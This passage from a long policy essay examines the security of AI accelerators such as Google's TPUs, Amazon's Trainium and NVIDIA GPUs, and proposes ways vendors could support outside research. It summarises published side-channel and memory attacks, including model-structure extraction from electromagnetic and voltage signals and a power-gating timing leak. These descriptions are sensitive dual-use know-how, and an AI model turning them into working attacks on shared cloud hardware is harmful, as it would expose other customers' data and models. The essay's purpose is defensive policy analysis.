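NVIDIA's longer list of CVEs also reveals less about its chips than it might seem. AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-292* (2026), an Amazon Linux notice from June, covers several flaws in NVIDIA's driver. Another driver flaw affected MIG, the feature that divides one GPU between customers. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-24197* (2026), the driver started some memory-routing hardware with insecure settings, which could corrupt data or freeze the GPU when somebody changed the partitions. These were all software mistakes that NVIDIA could patch.

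GPUThor, the most serious attack on GPU hardware, had no CVE at first, so the lack of CVEs for TPUs is weak evidence that their hardware is secure.

In August 2026 Amazon added counters that show how many memory errors ECC has corrected on its chips. A researcher testing a rented Trainium chip for Rowhammer, where Amazon's terms allow it, could use the counters to notice bit flips that ECC would otherwise hide.

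### Google's small Edge TPUs

Google also makes Edge TPUs, small accelerators that run neural networks in phones and other devices. They are separate products from the data-centre TPUs, so a flaw in one doesn't establish a flaw in the other. They are a useful comparison because Google makes both and anyone can buy an Edge TPU.

Google's *Pixel Update Bulletin* (2026) lists three Edge TPU flaws that the company fixed in Pixel phones in June. The descriptions come from the bulletin, CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-0153* (2026), and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0150* (2026) and *CVE-2026-0137* (2026).

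| CVE | Google's rating | Location | Mistake | Access the attacker needs first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-0153 | Critical | Code that writes to a message buffer | A faulty size check allows writing outside the buffer | Ability to run an ordinary program |
| CVE-2026-0150 | High | Firmware | A number grows too large, which allows writing outside the intended memory | Full control of Android (root) |
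| CVE-2026-0137 | Moderate | Kernel driver | The driver uses memory after releasing it | System privileges |

The security company CertiK found the Critical and High flaws. It reports in *AI Security Must Go Beyond the Model* that an attacker might use the connection between Android and the Edge TPU to run unauthorised operations on the accelerator or read data stored there. The article promotes CertiK's security services, but Google's bulletin confirms both flaws and their ratings.

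An attacker with root already controls Android, but exploiting the firmware flaw could give them something more. The accelerator has its own protection, and CertiK notes that phones use it for sensitive tasks such as facial recognition.

Google hasn't published its internal reports on these flaws, and it generally delivers such fixes as compiled drivers without source code. An outsider would have trouble finding out whether data-centre TPUs contain any of the same code. If they do, Google could have fixed that code there too without telling anyone.

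Confusing the products can also make the data-centre record look worse than it is. One CVE concerns a file called tpu.c, but Intruder, a security company that tracks vulnerabilities, lists the affected product as Android.

Physical access allows a different kind of attack. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *TPUXtract*, recovered a neural network's structure, including the type and size of each layer, from the electromagnetic signals that an Edge TPU gives off while running the network. They built reference signals as they worked through the network, and looked for the layer settings that best matched their measurements. This recovered the settings with 99.91% accuracy, even for networks they hadn't seen before.

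The attack didn't recover the network's weights, so the researchers would still have had to train their own copy. The attack also requires a probe close to the chip, so a cloud customer couldn't carry it out, though a dishonest data-centre worker perhaps could. A data-centre chip is much larger and runs many operations at once, so its signals might be harder to interpret.

### NCC Group's review of Private AI Compute

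At least one outside team has reviewed a system that uses data-centre TPUs. In 2025 Google hired the security company NCC Group to examine Private AI Compute, which lets phones send private requests to larger AI models in Google's cloud. The phone encrypts each request, and protected servers pass it to what Google calls a hardened TPU platform, which runs the model.

*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes the work, which ten consultants did entirely remotely in 100 person-days.

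| Task | Person-days | Did it cover the hardened TPU platform? |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the system's overall architecture | 21 | Yes |
| Detailed review of encryption and attestation | 20 | No |
| Detailed review of the entry server, the relay that hides users' internet addresses, the software log and related controls | 44 | No |
| Writing and reviewing the public report | 15 | – |

The architecture review covered six named parts of the system. If the consultants divided their time equally, they spent three and a half days on the TPU platform. That is enough time to consider whether the design makes sense, but not to reverse-engineer a chip or test its memory.

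The consultants reported 11 issues, none of them in the TPU chip. They rated three as medium risk, four as low and four as informational. Two of the medium-risk issues could let an attacker exhaust a program's memory. The third could, in some conditions, let an attacker identify a user from the timing of requests. Google was working on fixes for the memory problems. It said the number of simultaneous users made the timing attack difficult.

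Anderson and colleagues concluded that Google had strongly limited the risk from dishonest employees, and they knew of no commercially reasonable protection that Google had left out. This is good evidence about the system's general design. It is much weaker evidence about the TPU, because the consultants found their issues in other parts of the system, most of which they studied in detail.

The TPU hardware is also one of only three parts that could let user data escape, according to the consultants. The other two are Google's central system for authorising servers and its key store. The chip has to work on unencrypted data, because methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for modern AI. Whoever designs the chip could therefore add a hidden way to copy the data out, and the consultants accepted that users have to trust Google not to do so.

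Even with Google's help, the consultants couldn't check everything themselves. Google gave them documents, directed them to relevant code and answered questions in a chat. But they didn't have permission to inspect the data a crashed program leaves behind, so Google showed it to them over a shared screen. They also relied on Google's statement that only three programs handle users' raw data. They recommended testing the running system to confirm that the controls work as designed.

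An unpaid researcher would have had even less access. At the time of the review, an auditor needed access to Google's internal systems to check whether the servers were running approved software.

### What scrutiny found in other accelerators

Other accelerators give some idea of what researchers might find if they looked more closely at TPUs and Trainium. Intel builds one, called AMX, into its recent server CPUs to speed up the matrix multiplication that neural networks depend on. Anyone can buy these CPUs, and Intel documents the AMX instructions.

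Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues (2025) found in *GATEBLEED* that AMX leaks information through the way it saves power. The CPU switches off idle parts of the unit, and the next calculation takes longer while they switch back on. An attacker who measures that delay can infer whether a program has used the unit recently.

This matters because some AI models decide which calculations to do based on private information. For example, a model may stop early when it is confident of its answer, and it is often more confident about examples from its training data. The researchers used the delays to guess whether an example had been in the training data and were right 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing if half the examples came from the training data. They could also identify which part of a divided model had processed an input with 100% accuracy.

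Data-centre TPUs and Trainium also do large matrix multiplications, and their designers also have to save power, so the same kind of leak is worth testing for. These similarities aren't evidence that the leak exists. If a cloud company gives each customer whole chips, an attacker may have no way to measure the delays in another customer's work.

In *Achilles* (2020), the security company Check Point studied a much more closed chip, the Qualcomm signal processor found in many Android phones. The chip handles sound and images and can also run neural networks. Qualcomm controlled what ran on it, and few outsiders had looked at its software. Check Point found more than 400 vulnerable pieces of code, which Qualcomm grouped under six CVEs.

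Many of the 400 flaws came from code that Qualcomm's development kit generated, which programmers at Qualcomm and the phone makers then built into their own software. The count therefore exaggerates the number of separate mistakes, but it shows how far one mistake can spread when few people examine the tool that produces it. The 400 flaws account for only six CVEs.

These cases probably overstate the chance of finding a flaw in any given accelerator, because a team that spends a year on a chip and finds nothing may never publish. Still, researchers have found flaws in an Intel unit with public instructions, a closed Qualcomm processor, Google's own phone accelerators and Amazon's Neuron driver, so it would be surprising if data-centre TPUs and Trainium had none.

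### How much a clean record is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a clean record should change somebody's mind. Let p be the chance that a chip has a serious flaw, as judged before looking at the record. Let q be the chance that, if the flaw exists, somebody would already have found and published it. If a chip without a flaw always has a clean record, the chance that a chip with a clean record still has a serious flaw is

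p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)].

The value of q depends on whether a skilled outsider tests the chip, the tests find the flaw, and somebody makes it public. All the figures in the following example are invented, including the starting estimate of an 80% chance that each chip has a serious flaw.

| Situation | Outsider tests the chip | Tests find the flaw | Flaw becomes public | All three happen (q) | Chance of a flaw after a clean record |
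|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few testers, and the vendor often fixes flaws quietly | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% | 79% |
| Few testers, but the vendor publishes every flaw | 20% | 50% | 100% | 10% | 78% |
| Many testers without documentation | 95% | 50% | 90% | 43% | 70% |
| Many testers with documentation | 95% | 90% | 90% | 77% | 48% |

When few people test the chip, a clean record lowers the estimate by only one percentage point. Publishing every flaw they find barely helps, because they find so few. With many testers and good documentation, the same clean record lowers the estimate from 80% to 48%.

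The clean record of the little-tested chip should also barely change the estimate of someone who starts out more optimistic. If they began with a 20% chance of a serious flaw, they would still put it at about 19% after seeing that record.

Data-centre TPUs probably belong near the top of the table, because outsiders could only rent them until 2026 and there is no public manual. The NCC Group review raises q a little for mistakes in the overall design, but hardly for a timing leak or a memory weakness. Trainium's driver is further down, because its source code is public and at least one skilled outsider has tested it. It now has at least one recorded vulnerability, which is roughly consistent with its place in the table.

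Researchers have shown that several NVIDIA GPU models have serious flaws, some of which remain in chips that people use every day. These findings don't make NVIDIA's GPUs safer than TPUs, but they let NVIDIA's customers take precautions against known flaws, whereas TPU customers have no comparable information.

Nobody has publicly reported an attack on TPUs or Trainium through their hardware. People who favour secrecy could cite this in its defence, since a flaw does customers no harm if secrecy keeps attackers from finding it. But a lack of reported attacks, like a lack of reported flaws, is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed them, which is doubtful for timing attacks.

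Google and Amazon have better evidence than the public because they know how thoroughly they have tested their chips, what they found and which flaws they fixed. If their testers had the full design and still found nothing serious, their own q might be 90%, and an initial estimate of 80% would fall to 29%. Customers who can't see those results have no basis for the same confidence.

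## How vendors could support external research

A vendor can give internal documents to a few researchers it trusts, under an agreement that lets them publish their findings but not the documents. In Swire's model, this kind of limited sharing is the right policy for information that would greatly help both attackers and defenders.

The earlier extension of Anderson's model gives a rough idea of the benefit. This example keeps its invented figures but adds a vetted team that tests for 4,000 hours with full documentation, about five months of work for five people.

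| Hours needed to find a flaw | Design kept secret | Design shared with one vetted team | Design published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker who doesn't know the secret design | 55,000 | 75,000 | 30,000 |
| Attacker who has stolen it | 11,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |

Vetted access protects better than secrecy against both attackers, and better than publication against the first. Publication protects best against the second, the thief, because it attracts far more testing than one vetted team can do. To match that testing, the vendor would need 19,000 hours of work by vetted researchers, or nearly five such teams.

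A vendor can publish some parts of a design and share others privately, although the model treats the whole design as one secret. The main options follow, from most to least open.

| Option | What researchers get | Main risk to the vendor | Flaws it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals and memory maps | Facts they would otherwise have to measure | Attackers and rivals save the same work | Timing leaks, Rowhammer |
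| Open driver | Code they can read and change | Attackers find mistakes sooner | Missing checks, poor separation of users' data |
| Open chip design | A circuit they can simulate or build | Rivals copy it | Logic errors, leaks through power use |
| Inspectable server software | The programs that run in the cloud | Attackers study them too | Software flaws |
| Research device | A product with some protections switched off | Someone steals or misuses it | Firmware and kernel flaws |
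| Joint review | Source code and help from engineers | Leaks, embarrassing findings | Subtle errors in complex code |
| Independent audit | Internal documents, for a paid company | Leaks, though the vendor controls publication | Firmware and start-up flaws |
| Bounties and legal permission | Money and protection from lawsuits | Cost, many poor reports | Anything outsiders can already reach |

### Manuals, memory maps and drivers

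Vendors can most easily justify publishing information that attackers can already get with little effort. At the GPUBreach team's speed, a published map of an A6000's memory would save a defender eight days in an eight-week survey of the whole card, but it would save only three hours for an attacker who stops after six banks.

Both would also not need to develop a mapping method, though other teams have already published working code. A vendor's map could also be more accurate, especially if the memory manufacturer supplied the internal row order.

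Vendors could publish a simple list of everything that customers share on a partitioned GPU. It would show attackers where to look, but researchers have already found two shared structures in NVIDIA's partitions without such a list. The main risk to vendors is commercial, since the list might contradict their marketing.

Official documents can also save researchers from redoing work for each GPU generation. Mesa no longer updates its reverse-engineered names for NVIDIA's graphics commands, because its newer driver uses NVIDIA's official files. But Mesa has no official replacement for its reconstructed SASS encodings.

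Open drivers have the best record of helping GPU security research. GPUBreach, PAGE404 and two other studies of NVIDIA GPUs relied on public parts of the company's driver. Attackers can read the same code, but the vendor can fix flaws in a driver with an update.

### Open chip designs

NVIDIA has published the complete design of one small accelerator, the NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA). Anyone can load it onto an FPGA (a configurable chip) and study it. *MERCURY* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2023) used it to test whether one customer could learn about another's neural network when both share an FPGA.

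The researchers put NVDLA in one part of the FPGA and a small sensor in another. Both parts share a power supply, so heavy computation in NVDLA slightly lowers the voltage, which slows signals in the sensor. The researchers recorded these delays while NVDLA ran 160 randomly generated networks of 2 to 16 layers, then trained a model to turn a recording into a list of the network's layers.

After this training, the attack needed to record the victim's network only once, and its error rate was below 1%. It recovered the network's structure but not its weights. The attack works only if a cloud company lets two customers share an FPGA, and the leak might look quite different on a finished chip.

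Yan and colleagues compared nine attacks, including their own, on accelerators of this kind. Five targeted simplified accelerators that researchers had built themselves, and only two targeted NVDLA. An open design like NVDLA gives researchers a target closer to a real product. But NVDLA is separate from NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, and its publication reveals little about them.

Tenstorrent, which sells AI accelerators, publishes instruction-set documentation and low-level software for its chips, but not their complete circuits. This is enough to write precise timing tests, but not to simulate the whole chip. A larger vendor could do the same without giving rivals a design they could manufacture.

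### Whether documentation attracts researchers

If manuals attract researchers, AMD's GPUs should have received plenty of attention. Yet researchers have published more attacks on NVIDIA's.

Market share could explain why more studies target NVIDIA than AMD, even if manuals help a lot. Suppose NVIDIA has nine times as many GPUs in use as AMD, and researchers choose their targets in proportion. If good documentation doubled the research per AMD GPU, there would still be 4.5 NVIDIA studies for every AMD study. NVIDIA's GPUs also run most of the valuable AI models, so flaws in those GPUs get more attention.

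Intel's GPUs are an even weaker test because so few people use them. Manuals can also omit the feature that leaks, as GPU.zip showed.

Comparing one company before and after a change avoids some of these problems. NVIDIA open-sourced its kernel driver in May 2022, and the studies that relied on its code followed over the next four years. Interest in AI hardware also grew quickly in that period, so the release wasn't the only cause of these studies. But the researchers used the driver for specific steps, such as recording where page tables are placed, and this is better evidence that the release helped than the number of papers is.

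Documentation doesn't guarantee quick repairs. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* describes protection against leaks of data left in a GPU's registers. AMD began releasing driver updates in May 2024, but it lists June 2025 for the update that protects virtual machines from each other on the MI210, a data-centre GPU. Administrators also have to turn the protection on themselves, and it can slow the GPU.

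### Apple's research iPhones and server software

Some research requires control that a manual can't provide. Researchers can't run altered firmware on a normal chip, so Apple lends selected people a specially made iPhone, the Security Research Device. They can run any program on it, change the kernel, and install their own versions of some of the firmware that protects the phone's memory. They can also keep working after Apple patches the flaws they found, whereas a patch might lock them out of a normal phone.

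In *2024 Apple Security Research Device Program now accepting applications*, Apple reported that participants had found 130 serious vulnerabilities since 2019. It had paid for more than 100 of their reports, with a median award of nearly $18,000 and several of $500,000. The participants were already skilled researchers and would probably have found some of the flaws on ordinary phones.

Control over a device's software doesn't necessarily reveal its hidden hardware. Apple's research device programme was already running when the Triangulation attackers used hidden registers, but it apparently hadn't exposed those registers. A device for hardware research would need to come with a list of every register, including those meant only for testing.

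A GPU vendor could offer a similar debug card that accepts researchers' own firmware and records what each internal processor does. Such a card might have let Gu and colleagues watch the H100's SEC2 processor start up. The main danger is that someone could use a debug card or its software to attack normal cards, much as NVIDIA's test firmware helped people unlock its mining card. Debug cards should therefore use strong keys that no normal card accepts.

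Apple has been more open with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains that anyone with a suitable Mac can download the servers' software, run it in a virtual machine, and test changes to it. A public log lists every release. Apple has also published source code for a few key components, under a licence that limits its use, and offers up to $1 million for reporting a way to attack users' requests.

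Apple gave the tools to auditors and selected researchers before opening them to everyone. Vetted access can therefore be a first stage with a known end date.

The virtual machine is better for finding software mistakes than hardware flaws. Apple had to adapt the start-up process and the kernel, and the virtual machine uses the Mac's graphics hardware through a software layer. A researcher can't use it to measure a timing leak between two users of a real server. To make that measurement possible, a company such as Google would also have to let researchers test a dedicated TPU. Google could copy the software part of Apple's approach for the TPU platform that NCC Group reviewed remotely.

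### Google's reviews of Intel TDX

Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) is Intel's confidential computing technology for CPUs. Google sells access to virtual machines that use TDX and has twice published joint reviews of TDX with Intel.

Google Cloud and Google Project Zero (2023), a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, carried out the first review before Intel released version 1.0. Over nine months, the reviewers considered 81 possible lines of attack and confirmed 10 vulnerabilities, according to Google (2023). Intel fixed them before the final release. Google and Intel shared an issue tracker and met regularly, so reviewers could ask Intel's engineers when a document or piece of code was unclear.

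The second review took five months in 2025. It covered TDX 1.5, which lets a cloud company move a protected virtual machine to another computer without stopping it. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version added 34,862 lines of code. The reviewers had Intel's documents, source code and advice. Unlike the first team, they also had a computer that could run TDX, so they could try their attacks.

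Google and Intel's audit of TDX found five vulnerabilities and 35 other bugs, weaknesses and possible improvements. SecurityWeek's *Google-Intel Security Audit Reveals Severe TDX Vulnerability Allowing Full Compromise* describes the worst vulnerability. When moving a virtual machine, TDX checked the machine's settings and used them slightly later. In between, a dishonest operator could turn on debugging and expose everything in the machine's memory, even after the customer had checked the attestation report and sent in secret data.

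Access also helped the reviewers reject wrong ideas. They tried to make the CPU leak memory through its guesses about which instructions to run next, but the attack failed. Intel confirmed that the CPU stops guessing at that point, so the reviewers knew the failure wasn't due to a mistake in their test. Another possible attack depended on a counter returning to an old value. The reviewers used the source code to calculate that this would take about 2,285 years.

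Valamehr (2026) points out in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* that Intel had already made the code public, so privileged access does not explain all of this. Microsoft and Intel had also reviewed version 1.5 together, yet a flaw that defeated the whole system remained. The second review probably succeeded largely because skilled people had months to work on it, suitable hardware, and engineers who answered their questions.

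Intel didn't give even this team the source code for MCHECK, an undocumented and complicated component that checks the computer's configuration before TDX starts. The review also excluded attacks that extract information from a virtual machine's pattern of memory use. These limits matter less because customers can read in the report which parts remain unexamined.

A joint review of NVIDIA's confidential computing could answer questions that Gu and colleagues had to leave open. Reviewers with the source code could check whether the closed-source CUDA software encrypts what it should and determine what the exposed registers do.

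### Independent firmware audits

Google can ask Intel for a joint review because it buys so many chips. A small customer has to rely on audits that somebody else arranges, and often never sees the results. Dark Reading reported in 2023 that only some customers ever saw the results of firmware audits. That year the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared designs for data-centre equipment, started a programme called S.A.F.E. to help with this problem.

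The vendor pays an approved security company and gives it internal design documents, circuit diagrams and access to engineers. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, explain that an audit can have up to three stages:

| Stage | What the auditors look for |
|---|---|
| 1 | Flaws in a single component, often by reading its firmware's source code |
| 2 | Flaws in how components trust and communicate with each other |
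| 3 | Weaknesses to physical attacks, such as disturbing the power supply |

In one audit, auditors found that a device didn't clearly separate its main system from a new protected area, so an attacker in one could get into the other. In another, they quickly showed that physical interference could plausibly defeat the firmware checks at start-up. For the third stage, IOActive (2026), another approved company, recommends reviewing the chip's circuit description as well as testing the hardware.

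Auditors write a detailed confidential report, the vendor fixes what it chooses to, and the auditors test again. They can't fail a product, and the vendor decides whether to publish a short summary. If the vendor hides bad results, buyers can't distinguish a product that did badly from one that nobody audited. The auditors' main power is to refuse to issue a summary if the vendor didn't give them enough information.

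S.O.L.I.D., a newer set of requirements, could make the audit summaries more useful. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* recommends auditing a product against these requirements when it is nearly finished but can still be fixed. The summaries could then confirm that the product meets a standard, not just that it was audited.

The programme's first participants included the AI hardware vendors AMD and Intel and the memory manufacturer SK Hynix, according to MCADCafe's *Open Compute Project Tackles Data Center Hardware and Firmware Security*. But participants don't necessarily have every product audited, and a firmware audit wouldn't normally cover a Rowhammer defence built into a memory chip's circuits.

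An audit under the programme can also be published in full, as NCC Group did with its report on the firmware of Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that verifies the chip's software. Publication was easier because the design was already public.

### What vendors pay for

Vendors can also help researchers who have no special access by paying for the flaws they find. Current bug bounties leave out much of the hardware that AI companies depend on.

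| Programme, with the date of its terms | What it covers | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA bounty, November 2026 | Two software toolkits | $150 to $15,000 |
| NVIDIA disclosure programme, May 2026 | All NVIDIA products, including GPUs | None |
| AMD bounty, April 2026 | Listed products, including Radeon RX 9000 consumer GPUs | $2,000 to $30,000 for hardware; $1,000 to $15,000 for firmware |

Under these terms, NVIDIA would pay nothing for a Rowhammer attack on its GPUs. AMD promises security support for its Instinct data-centre GPUs but doesn't list them as eligible for a bounty. It also expects researchers to get their own hardware, and a data-centre GPU is much harder to get than a graphics card. Intel's bounty covers graphics products.

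Rewards for finding flaws in TPUs and Trainium are harder to predict. Google paid a bounty for GPUBreach, so it rewards at least some attacks on accelerators in its cloud. Google and Amazon could help by naming their chips in their bounty terms and stating the reward for each type of flaw, such as one that exposes another customer's data.

A bounty could pay for the months of preparation that hardware research often needs, which would especially help people without a salary or grant. People also report flaws to NVIDIA for other reasons. NVIDIA credits one researcher, Alex Matrosov, with four CVEs from 2026 alone.

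The rules can also exclude the most useful work. NVIDIA and AMD reject many attacks that need physical access to the machine, so neither would normally pay for an attack like Kate's on the mining card. NVIDIA's disclosure programme also forbids "large-scale automated testing". That rule makes sense for a website, but it could also block a Rowhammer survey, which is an automated test that can run for weeks. NVIDIA could state that people may run such tests on cards they own.

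Vendors worry that bounties will attract too many reports, and AI has made this worse. Apple now limits how many reports a researcher can have open at once, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple’s baffling bug bounty changes finally make sense*. It has also cut some rewards for common macOS flaws, in one case from $30,500 to $5,000. The researcher Csaba Fitzl warned that lower payments could drive people away or lead them to sell flaws to criminals. But Apple doubled its top standard award to $2 million for attacks that take over a device without any action by its owner.

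Apple also uses "Target Flags", which let software verify automatically how far an attack got. The idea would suit GPUs well. A vendor could put a random secret in one partition and invite researchers to read it from another. Returning the correct secret would prove a serious leak, and no employee would have to study a long AI-written report to check whether the leak was real. This wouldn't work for every flaw, because a leak that reveals only which program is running might never expose the secret.

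### Legal permission

A researcher may need legal permission even when no money is involved. US copyright law generally forbids bypassing a technical lock on software, which can include encryption on firmware. The Librarian of Congress has made an exemption for good-faith security research, but has to renew it every three years. The exemption covers devices the researcher acquired lawfully, and other people's computers if the owner or operator agrees.

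Someone who buys a GPU can therefore rely on the exemption more easily than someone who rents a TPU. The exemption also doesn't override other laws or contracts, and software licences often forbid reverse engineering. A vendor can remove this obstacle with almost no effort by stating in the licence that the ban doesn't apply to good-faith security research.

AMD promises not to sue researchers who follow its bounty rules, but it can't give permission on behalf of anyone else. A researcher who finds a flaw in an AMD GPU on a rented machine may also need the cloud company's consent. AWS lets customers test their own systems on its cloud but not its underlying infrastructure, and it isn't clear whether an accelerator in a rented machine counts as the customer's system or as AWS's infrastructure. Google Cloud expects customers' tests to affect only their own projects, which a researcher can't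 guarantee when trying to flip bits in shared memory.

A cloud company could set aside a few machines for security tests. No other customer would use them, so researchers could crash the chips or corrupt memory without affecting anyone else's work. This would be especially valuable for TPUs and Trainium, since most researchers can't buy either.

### Silence, favouritism and leaks

Critics worry that researchers who accept a vendor's help will lose their freedom to publish. This concern arose early in Apple's device programme. Cimpanu (2020) reported that Project Zero, the security companies Guardian and ZecOps, and the iPhone researcher Axi0mX decided not to apply. Project Zero normally publishes a flaw after 90 days, but Apple wanted to choose the date, according to Digital Trends.

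Apple's terms can also affect work that a researcher began without Apple's help. The current rules of the Apple Security Research Device Program require anyone who uses the device even just to confirm a flaw to report it promptly. A researcher who found a flaw on an ordinary phone might therefore avoid using the device to check it.

Bounty programmes can restrict publication. NVIDIA requires written permission before anyone publishes a flaw reported through its disclosure programme. AMD requires researchers to keep their reports confidential even when it considers them ineligible for payment. SC Media describes a researcher who waited 124 days to publish a serious flaw in AMD's update software. AMD reportedly refused to pay a $10,000 bounty for the flaw because that type of attack was out of scope.

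Google's review of Intel TDX led to a public 84-page report that included weaknesses Intel hadn't promised to fix. But Google is one of Intel's major customers and could probably insist on this, while a doctoral student couldn't. Agreements between vendors and outside researchers therefore have to guarantee everyone a publication date. Google Project Zero's 90+30 policy is a good model. The vendor gets 90 days to release a fix, and if it meets that deadline, users get another 30 days to install it before Project Zero publishes the details.

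Vendors that choose which researchers to support will find it hard to avoid favouritism. Apple requires applicants for its research devices to have a record of finding flaws in modern systems, and it supplies only a limited number of devices. Such rules keep out people who would waste the opportunity, but they also favour those who have already succeeded. If NVIDIA had required experience with Rowhammer on discrete GPUs in 2024, nobody could have qualified, because nobody had publicly demonstrated such an attack.

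A vendor could reserve some places for newcomers who submit a good research plan, or let a university choose the newcomers. Apple already lends devices to some university teachers for their classes. Publishing the basic manuals would also help, because people without special access could then do enough work to qualify for it.

Leaks are the vendor's main concern. If 20 people have access and each has a 1% chance of leaking the documents, there is about an 18% chance that at least one will. The vendor can reduce the damage by giving each team only the parts it needs and keeping the most sensitive files on the vendor's own computers. Vendors already take similar risks with their employees and suppliers, as the theft of Google's TPU files showed.

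### A plan for one chip

Suppose a company is about to release a data-centre accelerator that it will both sell and rent out. Several customers can share one chip, and the chip supports confidential computing.

Six months before launch, the company invites three teams of five people, one each from a large customer, a security company and a university. They work for five months, or about 12,000 hours. At an invented rate of $150 an hour, this costs $1.8 million, not including hardware and the engineers' time. The company pays the university team as well, but has no say over its conclusions.

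| Information | Public at launch | Vetted teams see | Published later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | Full manual and encodings | Advance copy | Corrections |
| What customers share on one chip | Complete list | Circuit descriptions of the parts that separate customers | Any leaks the teams found |
| Driver | Source code | Advance copy | Updates |
| Firmware | Signed, unencrypted files | Source code and debug chips | Source code after three years |
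| Confidential computing | What the chip encrypts on each route | Source code for the encryption | Full review |
| Memory | Map of addresses to banks and rows | Rowhammer defence and test results | Defence after two years |
| Review | Scope, and anything the teams couldn't examine | Each other's findings | Full report after the deadline |

The company keeps the rest of the circuit design to itself, because rivals could copy it and the teams can do most of their work without it. It never shares its signing keys. It also keeps secret how it detects abuse in the cloud, in line with Swire's model.

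For software and firmware flaws, the teams follow Project Zero's deadlines. If they report a flaw on day 0 and the company releases a fix on day 60, they can publish on day 90. If there is no fix by day 90, they can publish then.

Flaws in silicon get 180 days before publication, because cloud companies may need to change how they assign customers to machines. Researchers have already accepted embargoes in this range from NVIDIA, which lasted 118 days for GPUThor and 209 for GPUHammer. After the 180 days, the teams publish the flaw and the precautions customers can take, but may hold back working attack code for longer.

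The two-year delay in describing the Rowhammer defence is a compromise. Many chips will still be in use when the company publishes the full description, so attackers could benefit. But the vetted teams will have tried to break the defence first, and a known publication date gives the company a reason to fix the defence in the next generation. If the teams find a weakness that nobody can patch, the company can postpone the full description once, for a year, as long as it tells customers about the weakness.

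After launch, a vendor could offer a bounty that covers the chip, its firmware and its memory. It could also set aside rented machines for testing, plant a secret in another partition for researchers to try to read, and give written permission to attack the machines. Researchers who do well in these tests could apply to join the next vetted team, whether or not they have a degree or an employer.

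Details of the memory defence will probably be the hardest to obtain, because memory manufacturers may refuse to provide them. A large buyer could make sharing them with the vetted teams a condition of its order, but a start-up might have to accept the refusal. If so, it should tell customers at launch that no outside team has examined the defence, so they can decide whether to share a chip with strangers.
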